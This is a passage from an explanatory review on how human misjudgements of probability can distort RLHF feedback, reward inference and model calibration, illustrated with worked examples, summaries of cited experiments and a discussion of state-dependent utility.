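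Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, draw the same distinction for people who rate language model outputs. They propose testing whether stressful working conditions shift what raters prefer, but their reasoning applies to any shared error. Averaging reduces effects that are independent and centred on a stable preference, because these act like extra noise. It does not remove a persistent shift in one direction, even if the raters never influence each other. If the raters' errors are also correlated, the dataset contains less information than its size suggests.

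Random errors cancel only if they balance on the scale that the learner averages. Suppose half the householders underestimate the chance of burglary fivefold and half overestimate it fivefold. The first group would pay up to £2 and the second up to £50, so the average is £26, well above the correct £10. The way the learner combines people's responses also matters. In the earlier example, where each courier had walked the cliff path 20 times, about two-thirds had never slipped, but the average of their experience was accurate. Averaging what they would pay for protection gives the right answer, while following the majority would suggest that slipping doesn't matter.

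Ghosal and colleagues expected that estimating beta, instead of fixing it at 1, would partly compensate for misjudged probabilities, especially when a bias affects some kinds of feedback more than others. They tested this on simulated people who over- or underestimate the likelihood of good and bad events. But a single beta applies to every choice, so in the household example it can describe how erratically the householder buys locks and insulation, but it cannot change the inferred ratio of ten to one between the two harms. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) likewise argues that one fixed value is inadequate for systematic biases, and lets beta vary between annotations.

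Some of the error can end up in beta if the reward function can't account for it. For instance, an engineer might require the learner to give all household damage the same weight. The learner would then estimate a harm between £500 and £5,000 and treat the remaining mismatch as randomness. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) warn in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* against treating systematic errors as noise in this way. If a bias repeatedly stops someone from choosing the option they prefer, a learner may infer that they don't prefer it.

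### A feared shortcut

In a task with several steps, the learner may mistake a person's misjudgement of risk for a preference about something other than the feared event. *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang) gives the example of users who avoid a safe shortcut because they falsely believe it is dangerous. A learner may conclude that these users prefer longer routes. The paper's experiment found that changing people's beliefs about a slippery path changes their feedback.

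At the fork, a courier who thinks the chance of slipping on the cliff path is 20 per cent, when it is really 2, values that 10-minute path at −50 and the 30-minute valley path at −30. The courier therefore usually takes the valley path. From enough walks, a learner that knows beta can work out that the cliff path is worth 20 points less to the courier. It then has to find rewards that would produce the same gap if the chance of slipping were 2 per cent.

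One solution is a larger penalty for slipping. If a slip loses 2,000 points instead of 200, the short path is worth −10 − 0.02 × 2,000 = −50, which matches the courier's own valuation. By the q/p rule, the penalty grows tenfold because the courier overestimated the chance of a slip tenfold.

Now suppose an engineer has already fixed the cost of a slip at 200, perhaps from medical bills, and the learner may adjust only the reward per minute of walking, r. The short path is then worth 10r − 4 and the long one 30r. For the short path to be worth 20 points less,

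10r − 4 − 30r = −20, so r = 0.8

The learner infers that the courier enjoys walking and gains 0.8 points a minute from it, when the courier really loses a point a minute. Both solutions predict the courier's behaviour at this fork equally well, but they lead to different mistakes elsewhere. If the council puts up a handrail that prevents all slips, the learner with the exaggerated penalty correctly switches to the short path, while the one that inferred an enjoyment of walking stays on the valley path. In another town, it would also choose a 45-minute route over a 15-minute one when both are perfectly safe.

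The error can spread to earlier decisions too. If a safe lane leads only to the cliff path, the courier will avoid the lane too. A learner that assigns a separate reward to each place may then infer that the courier dislikes the lane. False hope can have the opposite effect. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example in which a person wrongly believes that leaving the left side of a grid leads to treasure, and the learner infers a large reward at the left edge.

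Overconfidence also inflates inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, simulated people crossing a grid that contained lava, a distant goal and a nearer stopping point worth less. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in an unintended direction. Simulated people who underestimated this chance headed for the distant goal even when it was wiser to stop early. A learner that assumes they understood the danger would infer from this choice that the goal is worth more than it is. In the simulations, the error in the inferred reward grew as people's estimate of the chance moved further from the truth.

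With a single harm, a misjudged probability changes how bad the harm seems but can't turn it into a benefit, because q/p is never negative. Wrong beliefs about where actions lead can reverse the inferred goal. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, simulated a person who wanted a robot to reach one corner of a grid and avoid another, but who believed that the effects of the robot's "up" and "down" actions were swapped. Two learners that assumed the person's beliefs were correct both moved towards the reverse of the person's actual preferences. People rarely have their beliefs exactly backwards. Reddy and colleagues also found that standard inverse reinforcement learning failed when simulated users had scrambled beliefs about what their actions did.

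### What each kind of learning copies

Imitation learning copies the mistaken act, so an imitator trained on the householder's purchases will pay up to £50 for a lock without inferring what the householder thinks about burglary. Reward inference instead stores the mistake as a goal and combines it with whatever probabilities apply in the new setting. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments can amplify even small errors in the reward.

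Reward inference isn't always the worse choice, however. Suppose both systems move to towns with different burglary rates, and that the imitator has no information about crime. The most each would pay for the lock is:

| Chance of burglary | True value of the lock | Imitation | Reward inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £1 | £50 | £5 |
| 1% | £10 | £50 | £50 |
| 10% | £100 | £50 | £500 |

In the safer town, reward inference does much better than the imitator because it responds to the lower risk. In the more dangerous town, it overpays by £400, while the imitator underpays by £50. Reward inference is always wrong by the same factor, so its errors in money are largest where the stakes are highest. It will also make decisions that the imitator has no basis for, such as the choice between the two houses.

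A third kind of system learns from people's stated probabilities. If trained on householders like this one, it would copy their belief and forecast a 5 per cent chance of burglary. This error is the easiest to find because anyone with crime records can compare the forecast with what happened, but they could not use those records to show that £5,000 is the wrong value for a burglary.

Engineers can accidentally count the same error twice by combining these systems. If an assistant takes its forecast from people and its goal from a learner that assumed their beliefs were accurate, it values the lock at 0.05 × £5,000 = £250, which is 25 times the true benefit.

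In RLHF, if raters judge factual answers that they can't check, the reward model largely learns to copy their confidence in each answer. Suppose raters are 70 per cent confident in one type of answer that is true 40 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent confident in another that is true 90 per cent of the time. A system trained to earn high scores will give the first type. Because training selects for high scores, it tends to favour answers that raters overrate. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk similarly warn that optimisation can amplify a bias that the reward model has learned. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) mentions several biases that could affect raters in this way, including a tendency to endorse answers that match their own beliefs.

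When raters judge actions instead of facts, their errors can distort the goal that the system infers. Gong and Zhang describe a robot vacuum cleaner that avoids the living room because it gets stuck on hardwood floors. A user who doesn't know this may give the robot a low rating even though it cleaned everywhere else. If the learner assumes that the user understood the robot's limits, it has to attribute the low rating to what the user wants, and may infer that the user places little value on cleaning the other rooms.

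### When is the error harmless?

False beliefs don't always lead to bad decisions. More generally, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that Skalse and Abate found the Boltzmann-rational model robust to a fairly wide range of specific misspecifications.

A misjudged probability has no effect when people compare outcomes that they have fully observed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) represents a person's belief as probabilities over everything that might have happened, given what they saw. If they saw everything and assign a probability of 1 to what happened, the expected value equals the actual value. A householder who has lived through both a burglary and a burst pipe can say that they were equally bad without estimating the chance of either, but would need those estimates to decide which one to insure against.

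The error also cancels if q/p is the same for everything being traded off. If the householder believed both harms had a 5 per cent chance, the assistant would infer £5,000 for each. It would make the right choice between the two houses and spend a fixed safety budget sensibly. But it would still buy the £30 lock, because the lock's price is certain, so the false belief inflates the inferred harm but not the price of preventing it.

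People are unlikely to misjudge the probabilities of a wide range of events by the same ratio. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so nobody can overestimate a 30 per cent chance fivefold. People also tend to overestimate rare events and underestimate common ones. In the 1978 study of causes of death, one group of students gave estimates about 190 times too high for botulism and 28 times too low for heart disease. If people paid for protection in line with those estimates, a learner with accurate mortality figures would infer that they consider a death from botulism about 5,400 times as bad as one from heart disease. The students only gave estimates, so real choices might be less distorted.

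Finally, an error changes a decision only if the decision is close enough to a threshold. The householder and the assistant both misjudge the lock only when its price is between £10 and £50. At £5 they are right to buy it, and at £80 they are right to refuse. The range for the insulation is only £5 to £10. The courier should take the cliff path whenever the chance of a slip is below 10 per cent, so a courier who believes it is 5 per cent when it is 2 per cent still prefers the correct path.

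Even then, the learner may infer the wrong goal. With beta at 0.1, this courier takes the cliff path 73 per cent of the time instead of 83 per cent. After observing enough walks, a learner that adjusts only the slip penalty would estimate that penalty at 500 points instead of 200. It would still choose the correct path at the original fork. But on another route, where a shortcut saves 15 minutes at a 4 per cent risk of slipping, it would put the expected loss from slipping at 20 points instead of 8 and wrongly take the long way round.

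## What evidence is there that these errors reach feedback and the systems trained on it?

An error in probability judgement distorts a trained system only if it changes the feedback people give, a reward model or other learner picks up that change, and the finished system behaves differently as a result. Psychologists have shown that such errors are common. The evidence for the three steps that follow comes from separate experiments. Most of them test only one step, and they don't all involve the same error.

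### Do beliefs about risk change feedback?

Shaheen and colleagues tested this with 211 people, nearly all from Arizona State University, who helped a cartoon elf plan routes across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. Routes close to the holes were shorter, so the best route depended on how likely the elf was to slip. The researchers calculated good routes for each map twice, once for stable ground and once for ground where the elf had a one-in-three chance of sliding into a hole from any tile beside it.

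Each participant saw maps drawn either as dry grass or as ice and snow. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely the elf was to slip on a route beside the holes, and drew a route of their own. They then read one of two messages, chosen at random. One described the ground as stable and the edges as completely safe, and the other described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs.

After rating the risk again, participants gave three kinds of feedback in random order. They chose between two routes, corrected a proposed route by dragging points on it, and interrupted a route by placing obstacles that forced the elf to plan again. All participants had the same goal. They never saw the elf walk any of these routes, so they could not find out whether it would have slipped.

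The researchers scored the feedback by how much closer it came to the routes for slippery ground than to those for stable ground. They used mediation analysis, which divides the message's effect on the feedback into a part that passes through believed risk (the indirect effect) and a part that doesn't (the direct effect). The indirect effect is the message's effect on the risk rating multiplied by the association between the rating and the feedback with the message held fixed. The ratings and feedback scores are in standard deviations.

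| | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the "stable" message on believed risk | −1.326 | −0.918 |
| Association between believed risk and feedback | 0.448 | 0.356 |
| Indirect effect through believed risk | −0.593 | −0.327 |
| 95% confidence interval for the indirect effect | −0.920 to −0.292 | −0.547 to −0.149 |
| Direct effect of the message | −0.475 | −0.662 |

The minus signs mean that the reassuring message made people think the risk was lower, which moved their feedback towards the shorter routes beside the holes. Both intervals exclude zero. The indirect effect looks larger on the grass maps, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers also found no evidence that the effect depended on the kind of feedback. An engineer is therefore unlikely to avoid the problem just by asking for corrections instead of comparisons, although the effect may not have been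 equal for all three kinds.

The researchers randomised which message people read, but not what they believed afterwards. Someone who still rated the edge as slippery after reading the reassuring message may be a cautious person, and caution could also lead to longer routes. Adjusting for the ratings and routes people gave before the message reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

The direct effect is also large. Believed risk accounts for a bit over half of the total effect (direct plus indirect) on the grass maps and about a third on the ice maps. Some participants may have treated "BE CAREFUL!" as an order, although the researchers tried to prevent this by describing the ground and not telling people which route to choose. A single five-point rating may also have missed part of what people believed, in which case the estimate of the indirect effect is too low.

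Even so, because the messages were random, the experiment is strong evidence that information about risk changes feedback, and decent evidence that it does so by changing beliefs. But the researchers created these beliefs with blunt instructions, and a belief that comes from a vivid memory might be weaker or harder to change. The elf also never walked the routes, so there was no true probability for participants to get wrong. The experiment therefore shows that feedback depends on q, the believed probability, but not that q differed from p, the true one. The researchers also didn't train a learner on the feedback.

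### Do beliefs about the system change feedback?

Raters may also misjudge how likely the system is to make mistakes. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. The cliff road is better unless the car sometimes drifts. A rater who wrongly expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference could lead the car to take that road and drift off the cliff.

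The regret model of Knox and colleagues scores each action against the best available behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues instead use the behaviour that the rater expects from the system. Suppose a risky action leads to a choice between gaining 10 and losing 10, while a safe action is worth 0. A rater who expects the system to choose the loss 30 per cent of the time values the risky action at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and prefers it. If the system actually chooses the loss 70 per cent of the time, the risky action is worth −4.

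They also prove a limit on the damage. Call the belief that would lead to the best trained system the ideal belief. If a rater's valuation of one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ, then

loss in expected return ≤ δ / (1 − discount factor)

With a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 point can lead to a loss of at most 10 points. The proof assumes that raters compare single steps, answer without random error, and train a system that can store a separate choice for every state.

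The researchers also tested a less tidy case by simulating raters and a system in a seven-by-seven grid, with a goal worth 200 points and cliffs worth −200. The system made random moves at a fixed rate, and the raters assumed a rate that could be right or wrong. The table shows the average return after training.

| Rate the raters assumed | True rate 0% | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
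|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Accurate raters produced the best system at three of the four true rates, but at 10 per cent, raters who assumed a flawless system did better. A false belief can therefore lower returns, but there is no simple rule in these results for how much, because returns don't fall steadily as the assumption moves away from the truth. The largest loss relative to accurate raters came when raters distrusted a system that made no random moves, which cut its return from 7.92 to as little as 1.71.

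Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people online for the human study and divided them into three groups. Before giving any feedback, one group watched a video of a simulated car obeying the traffic laws and overtaking safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips in which the car drove legally. Each pair contained a faster clip, in which a small mistake could have caused an accident, and a slower, more careful one.

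People who watched the crash leaned more towards the careful clips than people who watched the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. In random pairs with one person from each group, the crash viewer would be the more cautious about 31 percentage points more often than the safe-drive viewer. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

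This result is less secure than the one from the elf experiment. After attention and quality checks, the researchers had usable data from only 146 of the 259 people, and they analysed only the answers in which people reported extreme confidence. They had GPT-4 rate the tone of participants' written comments about the car, which showed that the crash video had lowered opinions of its driving, but they didn't ask anyone to estimate the chance of an accident.

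Expecting more crashes after watching a video of one looks a lot like availability bias, but the video was also real evidence about the car and would make a sensible person more cautious. To separate the two, an experiment would have to compare the change in people's estimates with the change that the video justified.

### Unreliable labels

Feedback can also be unreliable for reasons unrelated to probability. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and explain their choices. On some trials, the explanation page secretly showed the response they had rejected in place of the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of these 200 swaps, and some defended the response they hadn't chosen. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the least consistent raters from existing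 data, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

Neither result shows that anyone misjudged a probability. For example, a person may fail to notice a swap because they never had a firm preference. Wu's other experiments are more useful because they show how easily bad labels can go unnoticed. When Wu randomly swapped 10 per cent of the labels in a training set, a reward model's accuracy on pairs of answers fell by only 0.9 percentage points. When Wu swapped half of them, choosing the answer with the highest reward score was no better than choosing at random, although the scores kept rising as the model had more answers to choose from.

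### Do raters and reward models favour confident answers?

Researchers have traced misplaced trust in confident wording further into language models than any other error. Raters who can't check an answer go by how likely it seems to be true, so a confident tone can raise its rating without good reason.

Early evidence comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), which compared the errors that crowdworkers and experts found in answers written in more or less assertive styles. Crowdworkers were less likely to spot factual errors and inconsistencies in assertive answers. They weren't asked for probabilities, but this resembles what we would expect if an assertive style made them overestimate the probability that an answer was correct.

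*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examined phrases that express certainty or doubt. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with expressions of certainty 0.82, and statements with expressions of doubt −1.86. In the preference data, human raters also tended to reject answers that expressed doubt. But they didn't favour expressions of certainty, which were slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95 per cent) than in chosen ones (2.72 per cent).

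People can dislike a hedged answer without misjudging probability. Someone may reject "it might be Canberra" because it is less useful than "it's Canberra", while correctly judging how likely each is to be true. Hedged answers may also be wrong more often. A preference for unhedged answers would count as a probability error only if it remained after accounting for usefulness and accuracy.

A test on reward models removes some of this ambiguity. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached high or low confidence scores to copies of the same answer. The scores were random, so they carried no information about whether the answer was right. Reward models consistently rewarded the high-confidence copy more, whether the answer was the better or the worse one in its original pair. The paper suggests this may explain why language models are overconfident after RLHF.

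More recent work finds the same tendency to penalise hedging. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a review of how language models express uncertainty, interprets the penalty as a sign of bias in human preference data, and notes that overconfident wording is less pronounced in models without alignment training. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes bias against expressed uncertainty as common in reward models trained on preferences. Its experiments include pairs of wrong answers that differ only in whether they contain a hedge. A good reward model should score the hedged version higher. After the researchers reduced the influence of hedging on the score, the models favoured the hedged answer in pairs they would otherwise have ranked wrongly, and the direct answer in pairs they would otherwise have ranked correctly.

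But a reward model can develop a bias that the people who labelled its data don't have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) examined features such as length, structure and jargon. Reward models tended to prefer responses with these features (average correlation +0.36), while people, if anything, slightly disliked them (−0.12). The paper attributes this to imbalances in the training data, which a reward model can learn to use as a shortcut. Training could amplify a small human tendency to reject hedged answers in the same way, so part of the penalty on hedging may have arisen in training rather than from the labellers.

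There is moderate evidence that these errors reach feedback and the systems trained on it. Raters miss more errors in assertive answers, and reward models give higher scores to expressions of confidence that carry no information. But no experiment covered here both measures an error in raters' estimates of truth and shows that it produced the reward model's bias.

### Is overconfidence after RLHF a human error?

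If reward models give higher scores to confident answers, systems trained against them should become overconfident, and this does seem to happen. Language models start as base models, which learn only to predict text, and then go through post-training, such as instruction tuning (learning from examples of good responses) or RLHF. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and that instruction tuning and RLHF make calibration worse even when accuracy improves.

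The overview also lists causes that don't involve misjudgement by raters. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so training for a high score encourages guessing. The conversational format is another cause, because instruction-tuned models assign more confidence to an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as the user's.

The best test of whether human errors cause poor calibration is to train similar systems on the same data without human judgements and see whether the problem persists. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), researchers trained one copy of a small model to reproduce correct answers, another with reinforcement learning, and a third with direct preference optimisation on pairs of answers. They built the pairs from answer keys, marking the correct label as preferred and a random wrong label or, for some tasks, a blank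 as rejected. Copying correct answers produced good calibration, while the other two methods made it worse. These training methods can therefore harm calibration even when no human has misjudged anything.

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) made a similar comparison on mathematics problems, with rewards that depended only on whether the final answer was right. One measure was how well a model's confidence before it began reasoning matched the difficulty of the problem, where 0.5 is chance. A model trained to copy worked solutions scored 0.53 on average. One trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.32, which means it tended to be more confident on harder problems.

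Reinforcement learning doesn't always cause overconfidence. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), the starting model already gave nearly every answer a confidence close to 1. Reinforcement learning barely changed this, while training on correct decisions reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy to about 7 per cent on one task and 4 per cent on another.

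The choice of reward helps to explain these results. Suppose a model has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If it earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence it reports has no effect on its reward, so nothing in training pushes that confidence towards 60 per cent. Now suppose the reward also includes a penalty equal to the squared difference between the reported confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

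expected penalty = 0.6 × (1 − c)² + 0.4 × c²

The penalty falls from 0.40 when c is 1 to its minimum of 0.24 when c is 0.6, so the model does best by reporting its real chance of being right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) tested a range of reward schemes on three small models. With few exceptions, schemes that punished overconfidence less produced more overconfident models. A scheme based on this squared penalty produced good calibration in the example the paper shows in detail.

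Overconfidence after RLHF is therefore weak evidence that human probability errors have reached the system. We would expect it if raters overrate confident answers, but it also appears when there are no raters. Raters may still contribute alongside other causes. To attribute part of the overconfidence to them, a study would need to change only the raters and keep the training method and reward scheme fixed.

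### Do language models show human probability errors?

Another approach is to give language models the tests that psychologists give people, before and after post-training. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, did this for three biases. The one closest to the subject here is the certainty effect, a tendency to give extra weight to outcomes that are sure to happen. Their example follows Kahneman and Tversky's gambles:

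- $4,000 with a 20 per cent chance, or $3,000 with a 25 per cent chance
- $4,000 with an 80 per cent chance, or $3,000 for certain

The $4,000 option has the higher expected value in both pairs, but many people choose it in the first pair and take the certain $3,000 in the second. Probability weighting can produce this switch. Suppose people value money in proportion to its amount and weight probabilities by Prelec's formula with gamma at 0.65. The $4,000 option is then worth about $1,020 in the first pair, compared with about $870 for the $3,000 option. In the second pair, it is worth about $2,740, which is less than the certain $3,000.

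The score measures how much more often a model chose the $3,000 option when the payout was certain, from 0 for no difference to 1 for a complete switch. The base version of GPT-3 scored 0.00, a later version with instruction tuning scored 0.24, and one that had also gone through RLHF scored 0.67. Instruction tuning raised Mistral's score from 0.03 to 0.29. T5's score rose from 0.09 to 0.17, but the change wasn't statistically significant. In a slightly different version of the test, GPT-4 scored 0.20 and the RLHF version of GPT-3 scored 0.43.

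There are good reasons to doubt that this shows human feedback teaching human errors. OpenAI hadn't published exactly how its versions differed, so something other than RLHF could explain the rise to 0.67. Base models may also score near zero because they don't handle the question properly. In tests of another bias, the base GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever the options were. When the researchers gave the base Mistral model a few unrelated examples of the question format, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the instruction-tuned version's. Mistral therefore probably had the tendency before it was tuned.

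Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, studied where such biases come from. They trained two base models, OLMo and T5, on each of two sets of instruction data, using three random seeds for each combination, and measured 32 biases in every resulting model. Patterns of bias were more alike among models that shared a base model than among those that shared instruction data, which suggests that the biases did not come mainly from the instruction data. On a scale from −1 to 1, where higher scores mean the models fell more clearly into groups, the score was 0.104 when they were grouped by base model, 0.028 by instruction data and 0.014 at random.

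The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. But 0.104 is a low score, so the groups overlapped a good deal. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as training text, and the main experiment tested instruction tuning, not RLHF. The experiment supports the conclusion that biases come largely from the base model, but it doesn't show which part of pretraining causes them or what human raters might add.

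A bias that a system acquires in pretraining may still come from people, since people wrote most of the text. But it would have reached the system through that text rather than through feedback, so replacing the raters would do little to remove it.

Some errors in language models don't resemble human ones, and one is the opposite of base-rate neglect. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested language models that were told what share of texts were written by AI and then had to judge whether a particular text was. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated share from 50 to 90 per cent should multiply the odds by 9. After post-training, five of six model families adjusted their odds by more than that. In the modified rule introduced earlier, they behaved as if *a* were above 1, whereas base-rate neglect corresponds to *a* below 1. The paper speculates that the models treat the stated share as a hint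 about the expected answer. Post-training also made their judgements more extreme in general, which accounts for some of the change.

Probability weighting also varies between models. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had seven models choose between lotteries, then estimated a weighting parameter that works much like Prelec's gamma, with 1 meaning no distortion. The human benchmark was 0.685. Prospect theory fit two models' choices too poorly for their estimates to mean much. The other five ranged from 0.577 for a small Mistral model to 3.645 for a small Qwen model, with GPT-5-Mini at 2.888. Values that high mean the model gives small probabilities too little weight, the opposite of the usual human pattern. If post-training simply passed on human raters' errors, we would expect the models to agree more closely.

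Models may also have seen the famous tests before. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) gave a model called Jev a well-known conjunction problem and an edited version of it. Jev chose correctly in all 500 trials of the original and wrongly in all 500 trials of the edited version, where its average reported confidence was still about 95 per cent. The most likely explanation is that the original, or something very like it, was in the training data. A good score on a textbook problem therefore doesn't show that a model avoids the error, and a benchmark that relies on such problems will tend to underestimate how often models make it.

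### Has anyone traced availability into a trained system?

No published study appears to measure availability in annotators and then trace it into a trained system. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that psychological biases "likely" affect raters' preferences, but it cites research on people in general and doesn't measure raters. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* argues that biases in labels become embedded in the reward model, but its evidence that these biases matter comes from studies of doctors' decisions. The table shows how strong the evidence is for each step, for availability and for the errors that researchers have traced further.

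| Error | Occurs in people | Changes their feedback | Reaches a reward model or inferred reward | Changes a trained system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about a risk | Strong | Strong for planted beliefs | Simulations only | Simulations only |
| Misplaced trust in confident answers | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate, but training may add to it | Weak, because other causes produce the same result |
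| Extra weight on certain outcomes | Strong | Not tested in raters | Not tested | Mixed, and partly present before tuning |
| Availability | Fairly strong, though its role in some well-known results is disputed | Not tested in raters | Not tested | Not tested |

Language models are difficult to test for availability bias. *CogBias* (2026), a paper on measuring cognitive biases in language models, uses psychologists' standard definition, which depends on ease of recall. A language model has no obvious equivalent of the feeling that recall is easy. Researchers could check whether a model overestimates how often events happen when people write about them a lot, such as homicides compared with suicides, but this would show only that its training text was unrepresentative. The distortion could have come from newspapers without any rater making an error.

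To trace these errors from raters to trained systems, researchers could first ask raters to estimate the chances of several risks with known frequencies, some vivid and some dull, and then to compare pieces of safety advice about them. A second group would make the same comparisons after reading the correct figures. The researchers would then train a reward model on each group's comparisons and a system against each reward model, to see whether the first group's system overemphasized the vivid risks. Both systems would need to start from the same base model, because otherwise a bias from pretraining could easily be mistaken for one from the raters.

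## Can behaviour alone distinguish a mistaken belief from an unusual goal?

A courier who keeps to the valley path may overestimate the chance of slipping on the cliff, or may judge it correctly and mind a fall far more than most people do. Whether a learner can distinguish these explanations depends on which probabilities are available to it. For example, a householder who believes the chance of burglary is 5 per cent, when it is really 1 per cent, pays up to £50 to prevent a loss as bad as losing £1,000.

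| The learner knows | What it can work out from the £50 | What it can correct |
|---|---|---|
| p and q | The harm is £50 / 0.05 = £1,000, so the lock is worth 0.01 × £1,000 = £10 | The inferred goal and the decision |
| Only q | The harm is £1,000, but the lock's true value is unknown | The goal, but not the decision |
| Only p | The harm is £50 / q, for some unknown q | Neither |
| Neither | q × harm = £50 | Neither |

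A learner given only q has the right goal and can use it as soon as someone supplies crime records. Until then, its best forecast is the householder's, so it would also pay £50 for the lock. A learner given only p can calculate what the lock is worth for any level of aversion to burglary, but cannot tell how averse this householder is. Most inverse reinforcement learning starts with only p and assumes that q equals p. A learner given neither probability can still predict what the householder will buy, but has no grounds for judging £50 too much.

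The first two rows also depend on the householder giving a believed probability its proper weight. Otherwise, the learner would need to know the weighting function as well as q. In the last two rows q is unknown, and the question is whether more choices could reveal it.

### Two people who make the same choices

Economists describe the uncertain part of the world as a set of states, such as "the gas pipe leaks this year" and "it doesn't". An option gives the person some outcome x in each state s. If u(x, s) is the value of that outcome in that state, then

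EV(option) = sum over states of q(s) × u(x, s)

Now invent a second person with different beliefs, q′(s), which can be any probabilities above zero. Give this person the values

u′(x, s) = q(s) × u(x, s) / q′(s)

Multiplying by q′(s) gives q′(s) × u′(x, s) = q(s) × u(x, s) in every state, so the two sums are equal for every option. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, uses this proof to show that choices can't show which beliefs a person holds. Random errors can't show this either, because in the Boltzmann-rational model the chance of each choice depends only on beta and the expected values. With the same beta, the two people make the same mistakes equally often.

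Suppose two householders, Ann and Ben, are considering a valve that prevents explosions by shutting off the gas if a pipe leaks. Ann believes the chance of a leak is 1 in 1,000 a year and puts the harm of an explosion at £10,000. Ben believes the chance is 1 in 100,000 a year and puts the harm at £1,000,000. Each expects to lose £10 a year without the valve, so each will pay up to that much for it. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, Ben is right to pay £10 a year, but the valve is worth only 10p a year to Ann.

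A bet looks like a good way to separate them. Offer each a ticket that pays £100 if the pipe leaks. It is worth 10p to Ann and a tenth of a penny to Ben, as long as money matters equally to them whether or not the pipe leaks. But the proof applies to money too. If everything that happens to Ben after a leak matters 100 times as much to him, including gaining or losing money, he will also pay 10p for the ticket. (For an exact match, everything that happens without a leak must matter about 0.1 per cent less to him, because he thinks that state slightly more likely than Ann does.)

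This version of Ben is peculiar because money matters 100 times as much to him after a leak, even if the valve worked and nothing exploded. Most people would dismiss that explanation and conclude that anyone who pays 10p for the ticket thinks a leak fairly likely. They are probably right, but they are relying on a view about what people normally value, which they didn't get from Ben's choices.

### Savage's theorem and the value of money

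Economists and philosophers met this problem when they tried to measure beliefs. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had proposed that the bets a person will accept reveal the probabilities the person assigns. In 1954 Leonard Savage listed conditions for consistent choice and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximising expected utility, with one utility function and one set of probabilities. But the probabilities are unique only if the value of an outcome doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. When it does, economists call the utility state-dependent.

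Robert Aumann raised the difficulty with Leonard Savage in their 1971 correspondence, which includes the *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987). *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) describes the case from that exchange, in which a Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. A decision theorist tries to find out what Mr Smith thinks of her chances by offering him bets on the result.

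Suppose he thinks she is equally likely to live or die, but he would enjoy money half as much without her. A £100 bet on her survival is worth 0.5 × 100 = 50 to him, and the same bet on her death is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. His choices meet all of Savage's conditions, but Savage's method would put his probability of her survival at two-thirds. If money would mean nothing to him after her death, he would never bet on her dying, and the method would put his probability of her death at zero.

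Some kinds of state-dependence can be detected from choices. In another of Baccelli's variations, grief would make Mr Smith more cautious, so that a prize of £x is worth only √x to him if she dies. Suppose he can bet either on her death or on some other event that has a 10 per cent chance and can happen only if she lives. With £100 at stake he prefers the second bet, which is worth 10 to him against 5. With £9 at stake he prefers to bet on her death, which is worth 1.5 against 0.9. Beliefs alone can't explain that reversal, so an observer could tell that the value of money to him also depends on whether she lives. The observer couldn't tell this from his choices if grief simply halved the value of every pound.

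According to Baccelli, the only belief we can infer from choices that meet Savage's conditions is that an event has a probability above zero if the person cares what they receive in it. But a person can also give an event a probability above zero without caring what they receive in it. A householder who pays nothing to prevent burst pipes may never have thought of them, or may expect one every winter and not mind.

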